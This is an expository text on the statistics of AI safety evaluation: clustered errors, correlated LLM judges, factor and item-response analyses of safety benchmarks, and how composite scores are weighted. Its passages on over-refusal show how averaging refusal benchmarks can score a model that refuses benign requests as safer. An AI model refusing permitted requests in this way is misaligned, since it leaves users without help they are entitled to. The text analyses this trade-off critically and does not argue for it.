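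*A short survey of Stein's method* (2014) traces this approach to Louis Chen's 1971 doctoral thesis and suggests as a simple exercise the sum Y₁Y₂ + Y₂Y₃ + Y₃Y₄ + …, where the Y's are independent with mean zero. Neighbouring products share a factor, but the scaled sum still approaches a normal distribution as terms are added. Mathematicians are still improving the error bounds for such sums, for example in *Refined Berry-Esseen bounds under local dependence* (2026). The scaled sum can also approach a normal distribution when dependence extends along the whole sequence, if it fades quickly enough with distance.

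The ordinary standard error can be wrong even when the average of correlated results is approximately normal. Suppose the results of neighboring agent tasks have a correlation of 0.3 and all other pairs have zero correlation. Over a long sequence, the variance of the average is about 1.6 times what the formula for independent results gives. A confidence interval based on that formula would correctly use the normal distribution but would be only about 79% as wide as it should be.

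Evaluation items more often come in groups, or *clusters*, such as several questions about one passage. *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples* (Hansen and Lee, 2019) proves a central limit theorem for this case. Items in the same cluster can depend on one another in any way, as long as different clusters are independent. The theorem also limits how extreme the results can be and how large the clusters can become. In its main version, the size of the largest cluster must become negligible compared with the square root of the number of items as the test grows.

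The precision of a mean depends on the sizes of the clusters as well as their number. In an example adapted from Hansen and Lee, a test has 500 unrelated items and another 500 that come from five templates, with identical results within each template. There are 505 clusters, but the five large ones account for 99% of the variance, and the mean is only as precise as a mean of about 20 independent items. Moderate differences in cluster size do little harm. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, says normal-distribution methods should work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each, unless there is some other problem.

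### The design effect and the clustered standard error

The formula for a weighted sum also applies to items within one test. Suppose n items fall into clusters of m, each item has variance σ², and two items from the same cluster have correlation ρ. Each item then has m − 1 correlated partners, so

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect that Kaur used to work out the effective number of prompts. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* notes that the interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider.

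An evaluator can also estimate the variance directly from the results, without assuming equal clusters or one common correlation. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*:

SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

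Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks in 2024:

| Benchmark | What the questions share | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard errors are in percentage points. DROP has 9,622 questions, but a ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of about 9.3, so they provide about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, so translating a problem into another language adds much less information than writing a new one.

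The design effect depends on the correlation and the cluster size, so a tiny correlation can matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the differences between models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median intraclass correlation across nine pairs of models was 0.001, which gave a design effect of 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mostly from a few subjects. Fourteen subjects are too few clusters to estimate these correlations well.

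A regression model with a random effect for each cluster is an alternative to Miller's formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model normally assumes the same correlation in every cluster, whereas Miller's formula doesn't. If the two methods give clearly different standard errors, some clusters are probably more repetitive than others.

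Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur found an example in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where the model was disrupted in about half of its sampled responses to one flagged prompt. If harmful responses were rare and independent, they would be unlikely to concentrate on one prompt this way.

### How many sources a test needs

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when evaluators draw the same number of items from fewer sources. He used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems for each of four sampling plans, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same:

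| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide under all four plans, although the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, the interval missed the true score about half the time. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in the model's success, so a second variant of a template added little information. Qiu estimates that if an evaluator can use only 20 templates, taking ten problems from each instead of five would reduce the standard deviation by about 2%.

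The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole templates instead of single problems. Its coverage was much better than the ordinary interval's but still fell to 0.85 with ten templates, because ten are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu also tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, using the published results of 129 coding systems to simulate evaluations of 40 tasks. Coverage was 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. When all tasks come from one repository, every artificial sample contains only that repository, so the interval has no width.

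Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench, where differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. When the tasks came from a single repository, coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly more precise than drawing 40 at random, because it kept the mix of repositories more even.

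When a test has too few sources to estimate the intraclass correlation, it has to be estimated from other data. Qiu did this and multiplied the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated plans, this raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 for GSM-Symbolic and to 0.94 or 0.95 for SWE-bench. Earlier results from three coding systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten. The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates reached only 0.76.

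The textbook design effect can also mispredict how much the standard deviation grows when a plan uses fewer templates. It predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with a hundred, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The hundred-template plan used a large share of all available templates, so its results varied less by chance than the formula predicts. When Qiu corrected for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

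Evaluators also have to choose the right clusters. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and level. The design effect again predicted the spread fairly well when the mix of groups varied from draw to draw, but when he kept the mix fixed, the ordinary interval had a coverage of 0.99. Subjects and levels therefore add error only if another version of the test would contain a different mix. The large design effects on MMLU-Pro likewise overstate the error if every version of that benchmark would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions.

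None of these benchmarks measures safety. But red-team prompts often come from templates and agent tasks from a few environments, so we can use Qiu's correlations to see how much clustering could matter in the five-test example. Suppose the 40 agent tasks come from four environments with ten tasks each:

| Correlation within an environment | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error of the composite |
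|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.012 |
| 0.037, as on SWE-bench | 30 | 0.014 |
| 0.74, as on GSM-Symbolic | 5 | 0.027 |
| 1, identical results | 4 | 0.031 |

If results within each environment were identical, the nominal interval would be ± 0.061, but the composite would not be normal. The agent score could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The composite would have one peak near 0.86, when all four environments succeed, and another near 0.81, when one fails. All four succeed in 66% of repetitions. The true score of 0.84 lies between the two peaks. When all four succeed, the clustered standard error of the agent test is zero, for the same reason that the cluster bootstrap fails with one repository.

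### Components computed on the same sample

Components can share errors when an evaluator calculates them from the same test cases. In Pal's jailbreak study, for example, the four sub-scores come from the same 400 requests, so an unusually easy set of requests would affect them all. Sokolov and colleagues studied this problem for classifiers, using measures of accuracy, robustness (how stable the predictions are when the inputs change) and explainability (how much the predictions depend on particular features).

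Their solution is the *paired bootstrap*, which computes all the components on the same resampled cases each time, so the spread of the composite scores includes the correlations. Resampling cases separately for each component would remove those correlations.

Sokolov and colleagues also derived a formula for the error that comes from ignoring the correlations. Let dᵢ be the slope of the composite with respect to component i multiplied by that component's standard error. For an arithmetic mean, the slope is just the weight. The variance of the composite is then Σ dᵢ² + 2 Σ dᵢdⱼρᵢⱼ. Dividing by Σ dᵢ², the variance under independence, gives

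R² = 1 + (p − 1) × ρ̄

R is the width of the correct interval divided by the width of the interval that assumes independent errors. The effective number of components is p = (Σ dᵢ)² / Σ dᵢ², which equals the actual number if all components contribute equally and approaches 1 if one dominates. ρ̄ is the mean correlation across pairs of components, with each pair weighted by dᵢdⱼ. In the five-test example, p is 3.95. If the mean correlation were 0.3, R² would be 1 + 2.95 × 0.3, or 1.88, and the correct interval would be 1.37 times as wide as the one that assumes independence.

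The formula also gives a limit below which correlations are safe to ignore. A three-component interval is at most 5% too narrow if no correlation exceeds 0.054. For five components, the limit is 0.027. Few evaluators could measure correlations that precisely, so a paired method is safer whenever components share test cases.

Sokolov and colleagues simulated coverage with tests of 100 to 800 cases. Resampling each component separately gave coverage as low as 80.2% when the correlations were positive, and wider intervals than necessary when the correlations were negative.

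They then multiplied the scores of two systems that work in sequence. In a deliberately simple example, two classifiers assessed the same 300 loan applicants from a well-known German credit dataset. They scored 0.913 and 0.906, so the chain scored 0.827. Their errors had a correlation of 0.71, and accounting for it gave a 95% interval of 0.787 to 0.867 for the chain's score. Assuming independence would have given 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. If the required score were 0.79, the chain would pass under the independence assumption, but the correct interval includes 0.79, so the result would be undecided.

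The other example was a simulated AI agent whose actions pass through two checks. One check decides in advance whether the agent may act, and the other verifies afterwards that the action matched the permission. The combined score was 0.808, and the correlation between the two checks' errors was 0.31, so assuming independence made the combined score's interval 11.0% too narrow. Ignoring the errors shared within each check had a larger effect, making the intervals for the separate checks 12% to 20% too narrow.

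Assuming independence can also overstate uncertainty. On the credit data, Sokolov and colleagues tested robustness by swapping the highest and lowest values of each feature. The errors in robustness and explainability were then negatively correlated. Assuming independence made the interval up to 3.1% too wide for seven of the eight combinations of classifier and aggregator, and 1.3% too narrow for the eighth. When they instead added random noise to the features, this correlation became positive. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether assuming independence makes the interval too wide or too narrow without measuring the correlations for the particular tests used.

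These percentages come from one credit dataset and from simulations, with small classifiers instead of language models. Most composite safety scores use different prompts for each test, which removes this source of correlation but leaves others, such as shared templates and graders. The width formula holds for any smooth aggregator and any source of correlation, so evaluators can reuse it even if their percentages differ.

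### The minimum near a tie

If one component is clearly the lowest, small errors in the others don't affect the minimum, so p is 1 in the width formula and correlations have no effect. Correlations matter when two components are nearly tied, because measurement error can then change which one measures lowest.

Suppose two components both have a true score of 0.80 and independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.03. If the composite is the lower of the two measured scores, it averages 0.783, which is too low, and its distribution is skewed. Correlation between the errors changes the composite's average as well as its spread. The average is 0.788 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.80 if the errors are perfectly correlated.

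The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it draws samples around the measured scores, which will almost never be exactly tied even if the true scores are. Sokolov and colleagues made the inputs noisier until robustness and accuracy had the same score. At that point, bootstrap intervals for the minimum were 27% narrower than delta-method intervals for one classifier and 23% narrower for the other. Neither method is reliable at a tie, so we can't tell from this difference which interval is better.

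They suggest looking at the intervals of the separate components instead. For a release threshold, this means accepting the model only if the one-sided 95% lower limit of every component is above the threshold. If the true minimum is below the threshold, at least one component is too, and that component's limit will exceed the threshold in at most 5% of repetitions. This holds for any correlation between the components, provided each limit has the right coverage. The rule can be strict because all the limits have to be above the threshold at once.

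### Errors from a shared grader

A grader's leniency affects all the items it grades, so adding items doesn't average it out. Suppose one language model grades four of the five tests in the example, and that comparable graders differ in leniency with a standard deviation of 0.02. Leniency then contributes a standard deviation of 4/5 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the composite, which raises its standard error from 0.012 to 0.020. Even with unlimited items, the interval would be at least ± 0.031, so the invented model, with its score of 0.84, couldn't be shown to clear 0.82 by this standard.

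*CyclicJudge* (2026) separated the sources of variance on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. For a single rating, the choice of scenario contributed the most variance. But a benchmark averages over many scenarios, which reduces the variance from scenarios, while the judge stays the same. Differences between judges therefore accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score.

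*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that judges also had a large effect on ratings in AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests whether a model's responses cross safety lines in 12 hazard categories. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. No single judge was responsible, since all judge-related sources together still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance when any one judge was removed.

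The share of the variance in scores that is explained by the judge's identity varies widely between tasks. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that it was 43.8% for summaries but only 0.6% for translations. An evaluator therefore has to measure it on the test being used.

Some safety tests also use a language model as an *auditor*, which writes the probing messages that the tested model answers. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the tested model, the auditor and the judge. They ran eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios on models of three sizes, each in a normal version and a version with its refusal behaviour removed. They combined these models with auditors and judges of up to four sizes and repeated each combination ten times.

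They measured each effect by *partial η²*, the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1 because each value has a different denominator. The tested model had the largest effect, partly because the test included versions with no refusal behaviour. Among the normal versions alone, the values were closer together, at 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69.

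Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when evaluators compare two models with the same judge. A strict judge lowers both scores, so the difference stays roughly the same. This seems plausible, because the more capable judges agreed fairly well about which failures were critical even when their exact ratings differed. But the researchers didn't measure how much of the effect cancels, and a judge that favours one model's style would still distort the comparison. The cancellation also doesn't help a developer who compares one model with a fixed threshold.

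The auditor's effect doesn't cancel in the same way. A weak auditor fails to put pressure on the models, while a very strong one makes even the safer models score low. With the strongest auditor, the normal models scored nearly the same. A comparison therefore applies only to the auditor used. Gautam and colleagues recommend choosing an auditor whose capability matches that of the models under test.

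Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal these effects. On a 100-point scale, a normal model's score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run average. The average of nine runs was typically 0.9 points away, partly because those nine runs are included in the ten. All the runs used the same auditor and judge, so adding runs only gives a more precise estimate of the score that this pair produces.

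Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language-model judges. Dividing nine by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.391, gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

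*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 for ten openly available judges, which makes them worth 3.51 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. By the same formula, if the average correlation stays the same, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.206, or about 4.9, independent judges, compared with about 2.6 at the higher correlation.

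## Whether different safety tests measure one thing

Evaluators need the correlations between measurement errors, described in the last section, to calculate an error bar. Scores can also be correlated across models, meaning that models with high scores on one test tend to have high scores on another. These correlations help evaluators interpret the composite score.

Suppose true pass rates on two tests each have a standard deviation of 0.15 across models and a correlation of 0.9, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.02. The mean of the two scores then has a standard error of 0.02/√2, or 0.014, for every model. It would still be 0.014 if the correlation across models were −0.9. Measurement error slightly weakens the observed correlation across models, here from 0.90 to 0.88.

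### Factor analysis

*Factor analysis* tries to explain the correlations between many tests with a few unobserved traits, the latent factors. With a single factor, a model's standardised score on test j is

zⱼ = λⱼf + uⱼ

where f is the model's position on the factor, λⱼ is the test's *loading*, and uⱼ is a remainder unrelated to f and to the remainders of the other tests. If f has a variance of 1, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains a share of each test's variance equal to the squared loading, which averages 65% here.

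One factor can account for two negatively correlated tests, because a loading can be negative, but not for three tests that are all negatively correlated with one another. With one factor, the product of the three correlations is λ₁²λ₂²λ₃², which is never negative.

Adding a factor never worsens the fit to the observed correlations, so researchers have to decide when to stop. One common rule, Horn's parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the factor of the same rank in random data of the same size.

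### The two-parameter item response model

*Item response theory* starts from single items instead of test scores. It comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. Its *two-parameter logistic model* gives the probability that an AI model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's *ability*, which on a safety test means its tendency to give responses the test counts as safe. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The item's *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the pass probability rises with ability around that point. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes with probability 0.88 if a is 2, but only 0.62 if a is 0.5.

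The likelihood is highest at the ability for which

Σ aⱼPⱼ = Σ aⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each pass therefore counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. These weights depend on how well an item separates the tested models, not on how much harm a failure would do.

Each item contributes information of a²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability give total information of 25, so the standard error is 0.2. Four such items give a standard error of 1.

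### Where the normal distribution comes in

To estimate the items' parameters, researchers usually assume that ability follows a standard normal distribution across AI models. They then use the same distribution as the prior for each model's ability. Its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 set the scale's zero and unit, but its normal shape is a further assumption about how ability varies across models.

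On a long test of suitable difficulty, the assumed shape of the ability distribution hardly affects a model's estimated ability. Suppose models fall into two groups, with abilities of −1 and +1, and one model's responses alone give an estimate of 1.0. With a standard error of 1, the normal prior lowers the estimate to 0.5, while a prior with the correct two groups would give 0.76. If a longer test reduces the standard error to 0.2, the two estimates are 0.96 and 1.00.

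The prior matters much more when a model passes everything. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the likelihood keeps rising with ability, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. The estimate is 2.3 after 25 passes and 4.5 after 400. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate after 25 passes to 3.4.

Real safety scores bunch near the maximum. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A value drawn from a standard normal distribution has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding 6.

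AI models also come in families, so they aren't independent draws. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that many entries on a public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look too precise and biases the estimated factors towards the largest families. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) describes estimation from small groups of related models as an open problem.

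Estimates of the item parameters are also unstable when there are few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this by randomly splitting the models in half, choosing the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and re-estimating their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding priors for the item parameters raised this to 68%.

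The statistics that check the fit are a third place where normality is often assumed. The person-fit statistic l_z measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its ability. It is usually compared with a standard normal distribution, in which the lowest 10% of values fall below −1.28. Among 171 ordinary models on HarmBench, however, the lowest 10% fell below −0.87. The researchers used this observed cutoff to flag unusual models, which avoids assuming normality.

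### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

The same study, published in August 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two independent colleagues, is the broadest test so far of whether safety benchmarks measure one trait. The team collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks. They estimated a single ability for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

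One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three:

| Latent factor | Benchmarks | Correlations across models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, with the opposite sign, OR-Bench-Hard | 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 between these two and OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
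| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The refusal strictness factor was nearly unrelated to the truthfulness factor, with a correlation of 0.01, but had a correlation of 0.65 with the contextual harm factor.

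The exact number of factors is uncertain. Another version of parallel analysis found two factors, as did one criterion in a separate analysis of the individual items. Every method the researchers tried rejected a single factor, and they regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

The factors' names are more doubtful than their number. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, yet neither is in the same group as HarmBench. The groups do match how the benchmarks grade answers. All four benchmarks in the first group use a language model as the judge, the two in the second use other automatic classifiers or similarity measures, and the two in the third search the answer for set phrases. Some apparent differences in behaviour could therefore come from the grading method. The paper describes the names as summaries of the loadings, not as validated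 traits.

### An equal-weight mean of opposed or duplicate tests

If two tests have the same spread of scores and a correlation of ρ across models, their mean has √((1 + ρ)/2) times the spread of a single test. The same expression gives the correlation between the mean and each test. With the spread of 0.15 and standard errors of 0.02 from before, three pairs of tests compare as follows:

| Pair of tests | ρ | Spread of the mean | Standard error of the mean | Correlation with each test |
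|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −0.72 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.106 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Near-duplicates | 0.89 | 0.146 | 0.014 | 0.97 |

The first and last correlations are typical of the refusal benchmarks in the AISI study. All three means are equally precise, but averaging opposed tests cancels most of the difference between models. A strict model and a permissive one can then get the same score, and the mean is a poor guide to how either model would do on each test. When the tests are near-duplicates, the mean ranks models almost exactly as one test alone would.

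Together, these two problems can bias a combined score. If the score is the plain mean of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, each with the same spread, the correlations in the study imply that it correlates at 0.8 to 0.9 with each of the two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and at −0.32 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmless requests would therefore tend to score as safer, only because two tests reward refusing and one rewards answering.

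The five-test composite score for the invented model has the same weakness. Suppose the developer makes the model more cautious about everything. Harmful-request refusal rises from 0.95 to 0.99 and jailbreak resistance from 0.80 to 0.92, but the share of benign requests it answers falls from 0.85 to 0.72. The composite score rises from 0.840 to 0.846, although the model now refuses nearly twice as many benign requests.

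The AISI researchers also tested how well 25 items, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the ranking from a full composite. For the three refusal benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.79. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing benign requests counted as a pass, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed composite is a coherent measure of strictness, but it is unsuitable as a safety score because a model that refused everything would get full marks.

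### A test of HarmBench on its own

Averages can also mix different behaviours inside one benchmark. Stewart and colleagues looked for a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, in HELM Safety's results for 81 models. Three of the four suitable tests were too easy to be very informative, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. That left HarmBench, with an average of 0.67. After the researchers dropped two items, it had 199 direct requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 99 requests with a longer scenario.

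They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest and scored each model's predictions of the hidden ones by *log-loss*. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The best statistical model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322. Using separate traits for the three types of request lowered it to 0.258, which means the geometric mean of q rose from 72% to 77%.

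Much of this comes from the copyright items. The copyright trait correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two traits, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text in training, so a low score on these items needn't mean that the model is willing to help with a crime. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five repetitions, but the log-loss difference shrank to 0.015, so the remaining 298 items come fairly close to measuring one thing.

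The audit also checked whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability passed each item equally often. Their pass rates differed on 13 items, and on only one when the researchers matched models on ability within each type of request. This would happen if the single score mixed behaviours on which the two developers' models have different strengths. But matching within a type could also hide real differences between developers, because the ability estimate comes from the same items. Stewart and colleagues don't claim to have ruled that out.

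### Shorter tests with a single trait

Spagliardi and colleagues seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion, since they describe each of their six benchmarks well with a single ability. The rank correlation between estimated ability and the ordinary score was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, rankings based on six items chosen to suit each model had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 5,694 items.

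Neither result shows that a benchmark measures one thing. Ability and pass rate are both weighted counts of the same passes, so they will usually agree whether there is one trait or several. A few items can also reproduce a ranking when the models' overall scores differ widely. The researchers fit each benchmark separately and don't combine them, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm. They also say safety may not be a single trait, since a model can be robust to direct requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the text it reads.

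They present the finer separation of top models as an advantage of the method. For example, two models that score 0.957 and 0.999 on Anthropic Red Team differ by nearly five units of ability. But on a test of 1,000 items, those scores mean about 43 failures and one failure, so the ordinary scores already show the difference. The logistic scale stretches the top of the range without adding data, and the ability estimate for a model with one failure is very uncertain.

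### A general factor in capability benchmarks

Capability tests give more support to a single scale. Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 language models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover skills such as mathematics and following instructions. They preferred a *bifactor* structure, in which the score on each item depends on one general factor and one factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose strongly with model size.

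The bifactor structure fitted only slightly better than a single general factor, with an average error in predicted probability of 0.21 instead of 0.23 on responses left out of the fit. Flexible structures also fitted well after the researchers randomly shuffled items between benchmarks. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the factors correspond to the labelled skills.

Even with a strong general factor, the choice of scale affects which models rank at the top. Ranking the models by general factor gave an order with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model was in the top 1% of both. The new order isn't necessarily the right one, because the statistical model also adjusts for each model's size, type and contributor.

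The results also showed some trade-offs. After accounting for the general factor, models with one feature common in instruction-tuned models scored higher on the instruction-following factor and lower on the factor for a test of informal reasoning. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the tuning may cause the lower reasoning scores, though their data are observational.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

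The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the most developed attempt to put AI models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models that took different tests can still be compared if other models connect those tests.

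They chose the values of C, D and α that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameters, which is equivalent to assuming normal errors and a normal prior. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results per model.

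Epoch AI bases its case for one scale on the strong correlations it found between capability benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. The eight safety benchmarks in the AISI study had an average correlation of 0.10. A plausible reason is that larger models do better on most capability tests, whereas making a model more cautious raises some safety scores and lowers others.

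The single scale also predicts the benchmark results used to build it fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variance. Some errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity.

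They calculated error bars with a *sensitivity analysis*, moving one model's capability away from its estimate until the fitting error rose by 5% and using that distance as the error bar. This shows how tightly the data constrain an estimate, but the 5% threshold is a convention, so the bars have no stated probability of containing the true value.

Epoch AI has since changed the method, which now combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, according to its *Methodology*. *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch calculates intervals for versions of the index that cover one field, such as mathematics. Epoch typically takes 1,000 draws from the posterior and produces 10,000 bootstrap samples from them. For each sample, it re-estimates the model's capability while keeping the draw's benchmark difficulties and slopes fixed. It then reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile,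 a 90% interval that doesn't have to be symmetric.

The intervals for the general index aren't symmetric either. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150.0, with an interval that extends 2.7 points down and 6.3 points up, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with an interval that extends 2.9 points down and 9.0 points up. This makes sense if few benchmarks are hard enough to set an upper limit on estimates of a leading model's capability. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is symmetric, so it wouldn't show this difference.

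A number on this kind of scale has no meaning on its own. Epoch AI says that its index values are useful only for comparing models, and that they can shift when new results arrive, even for models whose own results haven't changed. A developer who promised to release a model only if it scored above a fixed value on a latent safety scale would have to explain what that value means for the model's behaviour, whereas a pass-rate threshold is easier to interpret.

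### A trait or a policy summary

A composite score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single trait. A consumer price index averages the prices of bread and rent to summarise what households pay, without assuming that both reflect some hidden quantity. A safety score can likewise be a *policy summary*, a weighted list of things someone has decided to care about. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes, but they object to using it as evidence that one model is safer in any particular respect.

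Under this reading, the low correlations in the AISI study aren't a reason to reject a composite score. Refusing to help with crimes and answering harmless questions can both be valuable even if models rarely do both well. The negative correlation then reflects a real trade-off, and the weights determine how much improvement in one makes up for a decline in the other.

The two readings also call for treating the same items differently. The AISI researchers removed items on which every model gave the same result, because those items can't distinguish between models. That is right for measuring a trait but could be a serious mistake in a policy summary, since a dangerous request that every model obeys may be the most important item in the test. Near-duplicate tests make the estimate of a trait more precise, but in a policy summary they count one concern twice, as Pal's composite did with attack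 success.

The weights, even equal ones, therefore need a justification that factor analysis can't provide. Suppose users send 990 harmless requests for every 10 harmful ones, and an evaluator gives equal weight to the share of harmless requests answered and the share of harmful ones refused. One percentage point is then worth 9.9 unnecessary refusals on the first test and 0.1 harmful answers on the second, so the evaluator has implicitly treated one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 unnecessary refusals. That ratio may be too high or too low, depending on the harm. The evaluator can instead base the weights on how often each kind of request occurs and how much damage a failure does, as in the risk estimates by Yu and colleagues, but both quantities need supporting evidence.

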